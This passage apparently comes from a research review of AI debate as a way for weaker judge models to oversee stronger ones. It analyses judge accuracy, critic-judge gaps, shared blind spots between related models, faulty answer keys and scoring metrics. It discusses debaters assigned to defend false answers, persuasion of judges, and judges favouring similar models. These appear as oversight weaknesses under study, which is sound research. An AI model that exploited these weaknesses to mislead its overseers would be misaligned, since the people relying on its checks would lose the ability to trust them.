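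Honest provers now face a difficulty. An estimator could also assign 99% probability to every step of a sound 100-step argument and reject the conclusion. The honest prover could show only that some step deserved 100%, an error too small to earn much reward. The protocol therefore needs a stability assumption. As Guan and Hou explain it, small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must not drastically change the verdict on the main claim. They list two further conditions: the subclaims must eventually reduce to claims that the judge can check, and the estimator must respond as well as possible to the prover's strategy.

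Stability is hard to achieve in mathematics because a proof usually fails if any one of its steps fails. If errors are independent, lowering the probability that each of 100 steps is correct from 100% to 99% lowers the chance that the whole argument is sound to 37%. An honest prover would need an argument with some redundancy, such as one that confirms the same result in several ways.

### Why extra rounds have made little difference

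Later rounds have contributed very little in experiments so far, although in theory they should contribute the most, because each one narrows the dispute. Kenton and colleagues found no significant change in judge accuracy when they cut debate and consultancy from three rounds to one. Their debaters spoke simultaneously, so in a one-round debate neither opening argument answered the other. Kenton and colleagues regard the result as a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, though trained debaters might make better use of the extra rounds. They add that Khan and colleagues also saw no benefit from more rounds on the hidden stories, perhaps because the opening arguments already settled those questions.

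On programming problems and visual puzzles, Elasky and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with and without the two rounds of rebuttals, problem by problem.

| Strong model and judge | Same verdict in both conditions | Rebuttals changed approval to rejection | Rebuttals changed rejection to approval | Change in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 99.2% | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
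| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 96.3% | 14 | 22 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 94.1% | 4 | 3 | −0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 93.6% | 39 | 24 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 86.6% | 28 | 104 | −0.2 |

Debate beat consultancy only in the first three pairs, and their judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Rebuttals had the largest effect on the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B. They mostly led it to approve solutions it would otherwise have rejected, but those changes were right about as often as they were wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, a full debate used about 60,000 tokens per problem, roughly twice as many as the shorter version.

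Elasky and colleagues also found no overall benefit from rebuttals on competition mathematics. Letting the judge ask questions, a possible way to focus a debate, had no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary tests with Qwen3.5-122B.

These results do not count against narrowing, because the protocols did not require it. Kenton and colleagues told their debaters to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument in round two and to answer the opponent's critiques in round three. They also told debaters that they would gain credit for introducing new arguments and lose it for repeating old ones, so a debater who stayed on one line until the judge had settled it could have lost points. Elasky and colleagues let participants discuss the solution freely. The closest they came to narrowing was telling the judge to trace any disputed bug with the specific input in question.

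A stricter protocol might have helped in one programming debate. The critic rejected a correct program after tracing it by hand, but its trace left out the line that lowers a counter at the end of each pass. The proposer pointed to the missing line in its rebuttal. The critic then repeated the same trace, and the rules did not require it to respond to the rebuttal. A narrowing rule would have required both sides to state the counter's value after the first pass. The program gives 1 and the critic's trace had 3, so the judge could have settled the dispute by checking one subtraction.

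Free discussion can also lead a judge to overlook a good objection. In the case where the gpt-oss judge invented a special rule for an input of 0, the critic raised that input in its final speech. The judge's reply disputed a different formula, from one of the critic's earlier turns, and did not address the final objection.

Even a protocol that forces narrowing may add little when the judge can see a short solution and the critic is good at finding errors. The critic can then name the contested step in its opening, as it did with the three-node tree, so later rounds can't narrow the dispute further. Later rounds should matter more when the derivation is too long to read, or when the judge can't evaluate the first objection without help. The 2026 training experiment with the Gemini models offers some support for this, since rebuttals helped only with the weakened judge.

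### A trial of prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game, in what they describe as its first complete empirical test. The questions were about long passages from the QuALITY reading-comprehension set, not mathematics. They started both the prover and the estimator from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and later tried versions with 3 and 8 billion. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash settled the final subclaims by majority vote over repeated checks. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce the squared error of its probabilities, and used reinforcement learning to train the prover to expose bad estimates and reach correct answers.

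Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without improving, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. With the larger models, the reward stayed near zero. The smallest prover's behaviour barely changed during training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the second had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although it could read the passage.

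Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory may not be learnable by standard training, and they call the failure structural, not merely a result of scale. But they also name small models and shallow debates as likely causes, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. A prover that can't split a claim coherently isn't yet playing the game the theory describes. They did not test obfuscated arguments, and they describe a comparison with ordinary recursive debate but give no results for it.

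Long derivations could make learning harder still, even for capable models. If one step in 100 is wrong, an estimator that gives every step a 99% chance of being correct has an expected squared error of 0.0099 per step, compared with 0.0100 for one that gives every step a 100% chance. The training signal for recognizing that the argument may be flawed is therefore only 0.0001 per step, which random variation could easily obscure.

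Guan and Hou recommend that future trials start with tasks whose final claims a program can settle exactly, such as synthetic problems with symbolic answers. Chains of price changes and generated logic problems would both qualify, and they would also allow a direct test of narrowing. Both debaters would submit every line in advance, and a program would find the contested step. The judge would then read either the whole free-form debate or only that step and the last line both sides accept. If the judge did no better with the single step, the obstacle would be its ability to judge steps, and a more elaborate way of finding them would not help.

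## Using generator-verifier gaps to predict which protocol wins

A full debate can use tens of thousands of tokens per problem, so an experimenter would like a cheaper way to predict whether it will help a given judge. The usual candidate is the generator-verifier gap, which is how much better a model is at checking solutions than at producing them. If a model solves a fraction S of the problems and correctly labels a fraction V of proposed solutions as right or wrong, the gap is

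G = V − S.

A model that solves 60% of a problem set and labels 80% of the solutions correctly has a gap of 20 percentage points.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

Finding a root of x⁵ − x − 30 = 0 takes some searching, but anyone can check that x = 2 is a root, because 32 − 2 − 30 = 0. The claim that there is no other real root is much harder to check. Substitution tests one number at a time, so the checker needs an argument that covers all the others. One such argument is that the curve has a single peak, at a height of about −29.5, so it crosses zero only once. Finding that argument is most of the work of proving the claim.

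*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) separates proving from checking using a standard computer science example of this contrast. The task is to set true-or-false variables so that every condition on a list holds. A program can quickly check a proposed setting, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one for every such problem. A claim that no setting works includes no setting to check. In *MathConstraint* (2026), a set of generated combinatorial problems, models often failed to find an object that existed and concluded that there was none. To refute that conclusion, a judge has to find the object.

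*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. Checking improved results more on grade-school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and true-or-false problems than on sets that depend on factual knowledge, where someone who doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either.

The formula can also give a large gap for a model with no skill at checking. A model that solves 10% of the problems in a set and then rejects all its own solutions judges 90% of them correctly, which gives a gap of 80 points. The gap is therefore hard to interpret without separate checking accuracies for correct and incorrect solutions.

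### Five pairs with the gap, three with a gain

Researchers usually predict that debate helps where checking is easier than solving, because a critic can then catch mistakes that an equally capable proposer made. Elasky and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on their five pairs of models for programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The strong models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but labelled 76% to 91% of the solutions correctly. All five pairs had this generator-verifier gap, but only three gained from debate.

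The last two columns of the table show how the share of solutions the judge approved changed when it also read the critic's opening.

| Strong model and judge | Strong model's solve rate | Debate's lead over consultancy (macro-F1) | Change in approval of right solutions (points) | Change in approval of wrong solutions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74% | +0.140 | +1.8 | −35.0 |
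| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 63% | +0.140 | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 61% | +0.157 | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68% | +0.014 | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65% | −0.002 | +3.4 | −0.6 |

In the top two rows, the critic mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. Opus 4.5, which solved only 29% of the puzzles itself, instead underrated many correct solutions, and the critic's agreement made it more confident in them. In the bottom two rows, the critic hardly changed the judge's verdicts. It may still have helped slightly there, since the experiment could reliably detect only leads of about 0.03 to 0.05 or more.

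The prediction fails because the generator-verifier gap measures how much better the critic is at checking solutions than at solving problems, and leaves out how well the judge checks solutions. Suppose a critic solves 60% of the problems and labels 80% of solutions correctly. If the judge also labels 80% correctly without help, the critic's opinion is no more reliable than the judge's own, however large the critic's gap is.

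### The critic-judge gap

Elasky and colleagues propose comparing the critic with the judge instead. Their critic-judge gap is the macro-F1 of the critic's decisions to agree or disagree, minus the judge's macro-F1 in solution-only judging. The gap was slightly negative for gpt-oss and 0.007 for the smaller Qwen pair, the two pairs that gained nothing. In the other three pairs, the critic was better than the judge, and judges who read the critic scored within 0.03 of the critic's score. For the larger Qwen pair, the critic's score was therefore between about 0.82 and 0.86, while the judge scored 0.661 from the solution alone.

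Elasky and colleagues add a second condition, that the judge must test what the critic writes instead of summarizing it. The two pairs without a critic-judge gap were also the two whose judges checked less once a critic appeared, so the five pairs can't show whether both conditions are necessary. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones, and two of them worked on puzzles that were much harder for their judges than the programming problems. The researchers therefore call the result a hypothesis that fits their experiments.

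### Giving the same debates to a stronger judge

A more direct test is to change only the judge. Elasky and colleagues kept the solutions, critiques and speeches in the larger Qwen pair's programming transcripts but replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with Qwen3.5-122B.

With the stronger judge, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 0.140 to 0.033. Debate's score rose slightly, from 0.833 to 0.837, but consultancy's rose from 0.692 to 0.805 because the stronger judge was better at spotting wrong solutions without a critic. With the simpler judge prompt as well, debate's lead was 0.019 and no longer statistically significant.

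Full debate scored between 0.833 and 0.847 across both judges and both prompts. Reading a critic seems to bring a judge from its own level to near the critic's, so debate's lead would be roughly the difference between those levels, as the critic-judge gap predicts. Either a better judge or a critic gave most of the gain from having both. Starting from consultancy with the smaller judge, upgrading the judge added 0.113, adding the critic added 0.141, and doing both added only 0.145.

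The remaining lead of 0.033 is harder to explain, because the same model was now both critic and judge. Elasky and colleagues suggest that the prompts caused it, since the judge's prompt was more aggressively sceptical of the proposer than the critic's. If so, the critic-judge gap depends on the prompts as well as the models, and an experimenter has to measure it with the prompts the protocol will use. Elasky and colleagues tried a similar swap on the smaller Qwen pair but discarded the results because the new judge often got stuck repeating itself.

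### Does the prediction hold for mathematics?

The June 2026 results on competition mathematics provide a partial test on new problems. The gpt-oss models, which had gained nothing from debate on code, gained 5.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy with debate compared with consultancy.

This looks like a failure of the prediction only when debate is compared with consultancy. The critic-judge gap uses the judge's score in solution-only judging, so it should predict debate's lead over that format. The choice of baseline hardly mattered on code, because consultancy and solution-only judging scored within about 0.03 of each other. On mathematics, consultancy scored well below solution-only judging, and debate beat solution-only judging only for the larger Qwen pair.

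For gpt-oss, the two formats performed equally well, as expected if the critic is no better than the judge. Pandit and colleagues had found the critic and judge almost equally good at judging whole olympiad solutions. They used different problems and solutions, though, so a proper test would measure both models on the ones used in the debates.

In their June post, Elasky and colleagues say the judge must also be past a "domain-dependent capability level" at which it starts to verify. That could explain why gpt-oss-20B gained on mathematics and not on code. But this condition can't be used to predict results unless someone can locate the level before running the debates, because it could explain either result afterwards.

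### How often the critic has to be right

A simple model turns these conditions into a break-even point. Suppose the critic is right about a solution with probability c. The judge's verdict is right with probability a when the critic is right and b when the critic is wrong. The judge's accuracy in debate is then

ca + (1 − c)b.

If the judge scores s without a critic, and a is greater than b, debate pays when

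c > (s − b) / (a − b).

For the larger Qwen pair, Elasky and colleagues report a judge recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. For illustration, if we use these recalls as a and b and assume the judge alone is right 70% of the time, the critic has to be right more than (0.70 − 0.466) / (0.875 − 0.466), or about 57%, of the time to improve the judge's accuracy. The table repeats the calculation for the other two pairs and for a better judge.

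| Pair | a | b | Break-even c, judge alone at 70% | Break-even c, judge alone at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 | 57% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 | 70% | No critic is good enough |

The required accuracy rises quickly as the judge improves. In the last row, even a perfect critic would leave the judge at 77.5%, below the 80% it could reach alone. The rows can't be used to rank the judges, because each critic made its mistakes on different problems.

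The model makes debate look worse than it is because it uses the same accuracy for the unaided judge on every problem. Critics mostly err on hard problems, where an unaided judge would struggle too. Suppose the judge in the larger Qwen pair, working alone, would be right on 78% of the problems the critic gets right and 50% of those the critic gets wrong. The critic then raises the judge's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on the first group and lowers it by 3.4 on the second, so debate improves overall accuracy whenever c is above about 26%. An experimenter should therefore score the judge alone on the two groups separately.

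### How much the judge copies

Elasky and colleagues worry that their judges merely approve whatever the critic says, but the same recalls suggest that this is only partly true. A judge that only copied the critic would agree with it equally often whether the critic was right or wrong. There are only two possible verdicts, so when the critic is wrong, a judge that is also wrong must have agreed with it. If the recalls are shares of correct verdicts, the larger Qwen pair's judge agreed with the critic 87.5% of the time when the critic was right and 53.4% when it was wrong. The figures are 90% and 44% for gpt-oss, and 78% and 48% for the smaller Qwen pair.

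So the judges resisted a good share of the false verdicts, either because they tested the critic's reasons or because they had already reached a different conclusion. The recalls don't show which.

A judge can also be more accurate if it always copies the critic. It is then right with probability c, the critic's accuracy. With the larger Qwen pair's figures, the judge's own verdicts are more accurate than copying only if c is below about 79%. If c is 90%, the judge scores about 83%, 7 points lower than if it had copied. Using its own judgment does give it some protection if the critic becomes less accurate or starts to mislead it. A critic-judge gap measured with an untrained, cooperative critic doesn't measure how useful that protection is, and it may not predict what happens after training rewards the critic for rejections.

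### Critics and judges from the same family

Elasky and colleagues drew the critic and judge from the same model family in every pair, and one model played both proposer and critic. Related models may make the same mistakes, which limits how much a critic can help. Suppose the judge alone would mislabel 300 of 1,000 solutions and the critic 200. If their mistakes are independent, they share about 60, and the critic could correct the judge's other 240. If they share 150, the critic could correct only 150.

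A judge that always copies makes 200 mistakes with or without the overlap. But an ideal judge, one that accepts every true criticism and rejects every false one, would make 60 mistakes in the first case and 150 in the second. Shared blind spots therefore do the most harm to judges that evaluate criticisms well, which are the judges debate is supposed to reward.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models agree beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. They then had nine models judge free-text answers to exam questions in 14 subjects. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the team controlled for the answering model's accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked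 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Choosing a judge from another developer may not solve the problem for long, because Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Lu and colleagues found a similar bias on a mixture of tasks that included mathematics. Checkers accepted wrong answers more often the more their own solutions resembled the solver's. The paper measured the benefit of checking as the share of approved answers that are right, minus the solver's accuracy. This is how much accuracy someone would gain by drawing new answers until the checker approves one. For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models, the gain was largest when the checker came from another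 model family and close to zero when a model checked its own answers.

One likely reason is that these models had already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Although this evidence suggests that another copy of the same model is a poor choice of critic, the copies that Elasky and colleagues used as critics labelled solutions well enough to help three of the five judges. Shared blind spots may have reduced the benefit.

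A commenter on the June post suggested that a judge may better understand a critic from its own model family. Elasky and colleagues replied that they expected the failures that related models share to matter more, and that they planned to test critics and judges from different families.

### Gaps by difficulty and model size

For mathematics, the most detailed measurements by difficulty come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The study had 15 models solve 2,347 problems from eight sets, ranging from GSM8K to competition mathematics, and check one another's solutions. It measured each problem's difficulty by the average success rate over 64 attempts by each model.

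Harder problems made checkers less likely to accept correct solutions, but had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. The checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which gave up the advantage that checking is supposed to have over solving. On hard problems, checkers had made a mistake in their own working in 39% of the cases where they rejected a correct solution.

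On problems that models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, even for the checkers that were best at solving. For a problem solved 20% of the time, subtracting the solve rate from that accuracy gives a gap of 45 points, although the checking is only 15 points better than chance. For a problem solved 85% of the time, the gap can't exceed 15 points even with perfect checking. The generator-verifier gap can therefore look largest on problems where a judge most needs help and the critic is least able to give it.

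The strength of the solver mattered more for catching mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, whose errors were more often part of consistent reasoning. Measuring the critic-judge gap on a weak model's mistakes could therefore be misleading. The models in this experiment are old, and most did not reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues report that longer reasoning helped and changed how checkers handled wrong solutions.

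A larger checker does not guarantee a larger gap. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was little more useful as a checker than Qwen2.5-7B when problems were very easy or very hard, or when the solver was strong. Lu and colleagues found that bigger models labelled solutions more accurately overall, but often accepted more of the wrong solutions when the solver was a related model.

Models can still check solutions to olympiad problems better than they write them. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 mark the steps of their own solutions. On nearly every problem, the share of steps a model marked correctly exceeded the share it had written correctly. This comparison avoids the flaw in the simple subtraction, because a model that approved all its own steps would have a gap of zero.

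The newest results come from *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which compared proving and checking on the same 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Experts had labelled 91 model-written proofs for these problems, and a checker got credit only if its verdict was correct and its explanation matched the experts' analysis. The table shows five of the 11 model settings.

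| Model | Proofs it wrote that passed | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 62% | 53% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 96% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 68% | 63% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36% | 82% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 96% | 32% |

Better provers were generally better at rejecting invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78). But proving ability was only weakly correlated (0.21) with the score that balances rejecting invalid proofs and accepting valid ones. GPT-5.5, the best prover, rejected nearly half of the valid proofs, often for conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation.

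Given these figures, it seems better to calculate the critic-judge gap separately for right and wrong solutions. If GPT-5.5 were the critic and gpt-oss-120b the judge, the critic would have the higher balanced score, 58 against 49, so a prediction based on that score alone would favour debate. A judge that copied this critic would catch about twice as many invalid proofs, but it would accept only about half of the valid ones instead of nearly all.

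## Checking that the experiment measures what it claims

Nearly every score in these experiments comes from comparing the judge's verdict with an answer key. A protocol can therefore clearly outscore another without improving the judge's ability to check derivations, or score lower despite improving it.

### A right answer and an unproved step

Elasky and colleagues used two pilot debates between Qwen models to explain why they had left mathematics out of their May 2026 paper.

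In the first case, the problem about sweets for 25 students, the critic endorsed 300, which is not the official answer. A judge who followed the critic would approve a wrong solution and be marked wrong against the answer key.

The second was the inequality for concave sequences, where the critic accepted an unproved claim about which sequence maximizes the ratio. The proposer had argued that the later terms should be as small as possible, but shrinking them could change both the ratio's numerator and its denominator. The final number was right, so scoring against the answer key rewards a judge for approving the solution and penalizes one who rejects it for lacking a proof.

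I think these two cases are less alike than Elasky and colleagues suggest. They present them as two versions of one problem, in which the answer key and the quality of the reasoning conflict in opposite directions. In the first case, the debate failed and the key exposed the failure, assuming the official answer is right. Only the second case contains an error that no answer key can catch.

Grading solutions by their final answers alone can give a good judge a lower score than a careless one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 700 of 1,000 solutions reach the right answer, but 140 of those have an invalid derivation. A judge that recognizes right answers and never reads a derivation scores 100%. A judge that accepts every valid derivation and rejects every invalid one scores 86%, because its 140 justified rejections count as mistakes. A critic who taught the judge to notice unproved steps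 would therefore lower debate's score. The proportion in this example is plausible, since o3's score fell by almost 30% when Dekoninck and colleagues required a valid proof as well as a right answer.

By the time Elasky and colleagues added mathematics in June, they had greatly improved the labels of one problem set, IMO-AnswerBench, so the key wrongly marks fewer solutions right or wrong. But even a perfect key cannot detect unproved steps, because it tests only the final answer. The June pool also includes the hard half of OlymMATH, the source of the sweets problem, and they do not list that half among the sets they relabelled. In May they had called rubric grading, which can give marks for individual steps, the natural next step for mathematics, but the June results still rely on final answers. Those results therefore show how well judges recognize right answers, which is only indirect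 evidence of how well they check derivations.

### When the key is wrong

Suppose the key for the price problem wrongly gives $80, and the proposer also answers $80. In consultancy, the judge reads one confident defence, approves the answer and gets credit. In debate, the critic points out that 25% of $100 is $25, so the judge correctly rejects $80 and is marked wrong. Better critics cause more of these scoring errors.

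Labeling errors unrelated to the protocol do less harm. If the answer key mislabels a fraction e of the solutions in this way, a true accuracy lead of L points shows up as (1 − 2e)L points. With 5% of the labels wrong, a 10-point lead shrinks to 9 points, so the better protocol still scores higher.

Wrong labels distort the comparison more if debate helps the judge most on the mislabelled solutions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 solutions have the wrong label. On the other 950, the judge is right 80% of the time with debate and 76% with consultancy. On the 50, the judge is actually right 90% of the time with debate and 40% with consultancy. Debate's true lead is 6.3 points, but its lead when scored against the labels is only 1.3 points.

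Elasky and colleagues found faulty labels in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks scored by automatic tests. One task is to produce a series of dates that includes both endpoints. From 1 to 10 January there are 10 dates, but the test required 9. Both debaters wrote programs that produced 10 and the judge approved them, but the programs failed the test. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the tasks, most often an ambiguous specification.

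In May, Elasky and Nakasako attributed an alarming result from their earlier work to faulty specifications and tests. The judge had approved 90% of wrong programs under debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the solutions. But in the February 2026 post that first gave these figures, they blamed the judge. Two proposers had each written a program, and when both were wrong, the judge apparently concluded from their confident exchanges that one of them must be right. With two consultants who never answered each other, the judge approved only 39% of wrong programs.

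The February experiments also used a version of BigCodeBench that the team had already cleaned. Some bad tests may have remained, because the first clean-up had identified 171 tasks with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous specifications, far fewer than the later review flagged. Both explanations may be partly right. Running the same debates on the fully reviewed tasks would help to distinguish them, but the team doesn't report doing this.

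The May argument also combines two effects that change debate's measured accuracy in opposite directions. If a critic correctly predicts that a sound program will fail a faulty test, and the judge then rejects the program, the verdict agrees with the test and measured accuracy rises even though the judge was wrong. If a proposer persuades the judge to approve a sound program that the test fails, the approval is counted as a false acceptance even though the judge was right. Only the second effect could help explain the 90%. It is also more likely in mathematics, where a critic usually can't predict a mistake in the answer key.

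Disagreements between debaters are a good place to look for bad labels. The BigCodeBench review started from debate transcripts and independently found nine of ten bugs that users had reported publicly. But an experimenter who rechecks only the labels disputed in debates will mostly make corrections that favour debate. A fairer audit would take disputed labels from every protocol, add a random sample of undisputed ones, and not tell the expert checking them which protocol each came from.

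### One change, three sizes of gain

Even when the answer key has no errors, the apparent size of debate's advantage depends on the metric. Elasky and colleagues reported these gains for debate over full consultancy on competition mathematics, in percentage points, with 95% intervals for balanced accuracy.

| Strong model and judge | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +15.5 | +6.3 (3.2 to 9.5) | +2.5 |
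| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +6.4 | +5.8 (2.6 to 9.2) | +5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | +2.3 (−0.8 to 5.2) | +1.5 |

By macro-F1, the larger Qwen pair gains more than twice as much as gpt-oss. By accuracy, it gains half as much.

Macro-F1 depends partly on how often the judge approves, even if it is only guessing. Suppose a share r of the solutions is right and the judge approves a share q at random. Its expected F1 is about 2rq/(r + q) for right solutions and 2(1 − r)(1 − q)/(2 − r − q) for wrong ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two:

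rq/(r + q) + (1 − r)(1 − q)/(2 − r − q).

When half the solutions are right, a judge that approves half of them at random, without checking any, has an expected accuracy of 0.50: 0.25 from approving right solutions and 0.25 from rejecting wrong ones. A judge that approves 90% at random has the same expected accuracy, with 0.45 from approvals and 0.05 from rejections.

Julian Michael raised this objection in a comment on the June post. Judges agree with the solver more often in consultancy, so macro-F1 could favour debate even if both judges were guessing. His example gave 0.18 for a judge that approves 90% of answers. The correct macro-F1 is 0.40, but that is still enough of a drop to support his point. He noted that earlier experiments had avoided the problem by using accuracy with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

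Elasky and colleagues replied that their solutions are not evenly split between correct and incorrect, so accuracy would reward a judge for approving everything. A judge that approved all of Claude Opus 4.6's puzzle solutions would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. They also tested the objection on programming problems, where the larger Qwen pair's judge approved 79.0% of solutions in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. By the formula, approving solutions at random at those rates gives a macro-F1 of 0.498 and 0.487, respectively. The difference in approval rates therefore explains about 1 point of debate's 14-point lead.

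Their other check used Youden's J, the share of correct solutions the judge approves minus the share of wrong solutions it approves. A judge that guesses has a J of zero however often it approves. Debate's lead over consultancy in J was significant for the larger Qwen pair and gpt-oss on mathematics. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two metrics rank judges in the same order. Michael was right about the metric, but the reply shows that a different approval rate can't explain the whole gain.

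The size of the gain is still uncertain. The invented counts below reproduce the larger Qwen pair's gains in accuracy and balanced accuracy, and their starting macro-F1 is almost the same as that of the pair's consultancy judge.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions approved, out of 750 | 750 | 740 |
| Wrong solutions rejected, out of 250 | 28 | 63 |
| Accuracy | 77.8% | 80.3% |
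| Balanced accuracy | 55.6% | 61.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.536 | 0.636 |

Debate adds 25 correct verdicts per 1,000, a 2.5-point gain in accuracy. Balanced accuracy rises more because it gives wrong solutions half the weight, although they are only a quarter of the total. Macro-F1 rises most because the F1 score for wrong solutions almost doubles, from 0.20 to 0.39.

But macro-F1 rises by only 10 points here, while the published gain is 15.5. With other counts, it could rise by at most about 12 points from that starting level, given those gains in accuracy and balanced accuracy and a proposer accuracy between 55% and 78%, the range the team gives. The team may have used slightly different sets of verdicts for the different metrics, or averaged over the three problem sets in different ways. Until someone can explain the difference from the underlying counts, the 6.3-point gain in balanced accuracy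 is the safer figure to quote.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to prefer J or balanced accuracy when a judge's verdicts will be used to compare models. If two solvers' accuracies differ by Δ, their approval rates differ by J × Δ, provided the judge approves correct solutions at the same rate for both solvers and wrong solutions at the same rate for both. In the invented counts, J is 0.11 for consultancy and 0.24 for debate, so if a solver's accuracy improved from 60% to 70%, its approval rate would rise by 1.1 percentage points under consultancy and 2.4 under debate. Training can break the condition, since a solver may learn to write wrong solutions that this judge tends to approve.

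In simulations, Collot and colleagues used each metric to pick one of three judges. They picked the judge that best ranked a set of models 75% of the time with balanced accuracy, 71% with macro-F1 and 68% with plain accuracy. The advantage is modest, and the simulated judges had random error rates, so the exact figures would not carry over to debate. Publishing the approval rates for right and wrong solutions would be better than publishing any single score, because readers could then weigh the errors themselves. Elasky and colleagues give balanced accuracy only for the comparison with consultancy, so readers can't tell whether the larger Qwen pair's 0.049 lead in macro-F1 over solution-only judging would hold under balanced accuracy.

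### Scoring what the protocol rewards

Sudhir and colleagues object to using judge accuracy to compare debate with consultancy, because accuracy in consultancy depends on how often the consultant defends a wrong answer.

In the earlier price example, the judge believed a consultant defending the right answer, $75, with probability 90% and one defending $80 with probability 60%. With an even split of consultants, the judge gave the right answer an average probability of 65%, below the 75% the judge gave it unaided. If only a tenth of the consultants defended $80, the average would be 85% and consultancy would look better, even though the judge would respond to each argument in the same way.

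Their agent score difference removes this dependence. The experimenter runs the protocol once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. The score is

log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the judge's probability for the true answer in the first run and p(false) is its probability for the false answer in the second. A score of zero means that the agent gains nothing by telling the truth, and a negative score means that lying pays.

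In the example, consultancy scores log 0.9 − log 0.6 = 0.41, using natural logarithms, and the judge alone scores log 0.75 − log 0.25 = 1.10. These scores stay the same however many consultants are honest. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the two runs produce the same transcript, so p(false) is 1 − p(true), and the score is another way of measuring the judge's accuracy. The new score mainly changes how consultancy compares with the other protocols. *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems*, by the same three researchers, had compared the protocols by the judge's performance.

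The team's results use a version based on squared errors, because logarithms can become infinite. By their formula, this version equals 2 × (p(true) − p(false)). The choice of version can change the ranking. For example, a more sceptical judge than the consultancy judge above might give an answer a probability of 40% after a true defence and 20% after a false one. This judge would have a higher logarithmic score than the consultancy judge (0.69 against 0.41) but a lower squared-error score (0.40 against 0.60).

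On 100 grade-school problems, the judge alone scored 1.24 out of a possible 2, which corresponds to an average probability of about 81% for the right answer. The four versions of debate scored 1.37 to 1.42 (about 84% to 86%), and the four versions of consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37 (about 57% to 59%). Debate therefore beat the judge alone by only 3 to 5 percentage points.

Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores as well as the average, since a protocol that usually rewards the truth might still let through one dangerous falsehood. They also acknowledge that their score only works if a model told to defend a falsehood does so about as well as a model that is actually dishonest.

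### Debaters who are bad at being wrong

These experiments assume that models will argue well for wrong answers, but often they don't. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots that the team abandoned largely for this reason. Each pilot had 10 debates and 10 consultancies, in which judges who couldn't program had to decide which of two outputs a short program would produce.

In the first pilot, GPT-4 Turbo argued about easy programs, and the judges were right in all 10 consultancies and in 8 of the debates. One program counted sentences beginning with "I", and a consultant had to defend the claim that "Hello world" contained one. When the judge pressed for a reason, the consultant appealed to an abstract, metaphorical reading of the program, which did not convince the judge.

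Ten trials are too few to compare the protocols. The author concluded instead that such high accuracy in consultancy meant the experiment was not valid. It was supposed to imitate an expert who can mislead a layperson, but the models were not misleading anyone.

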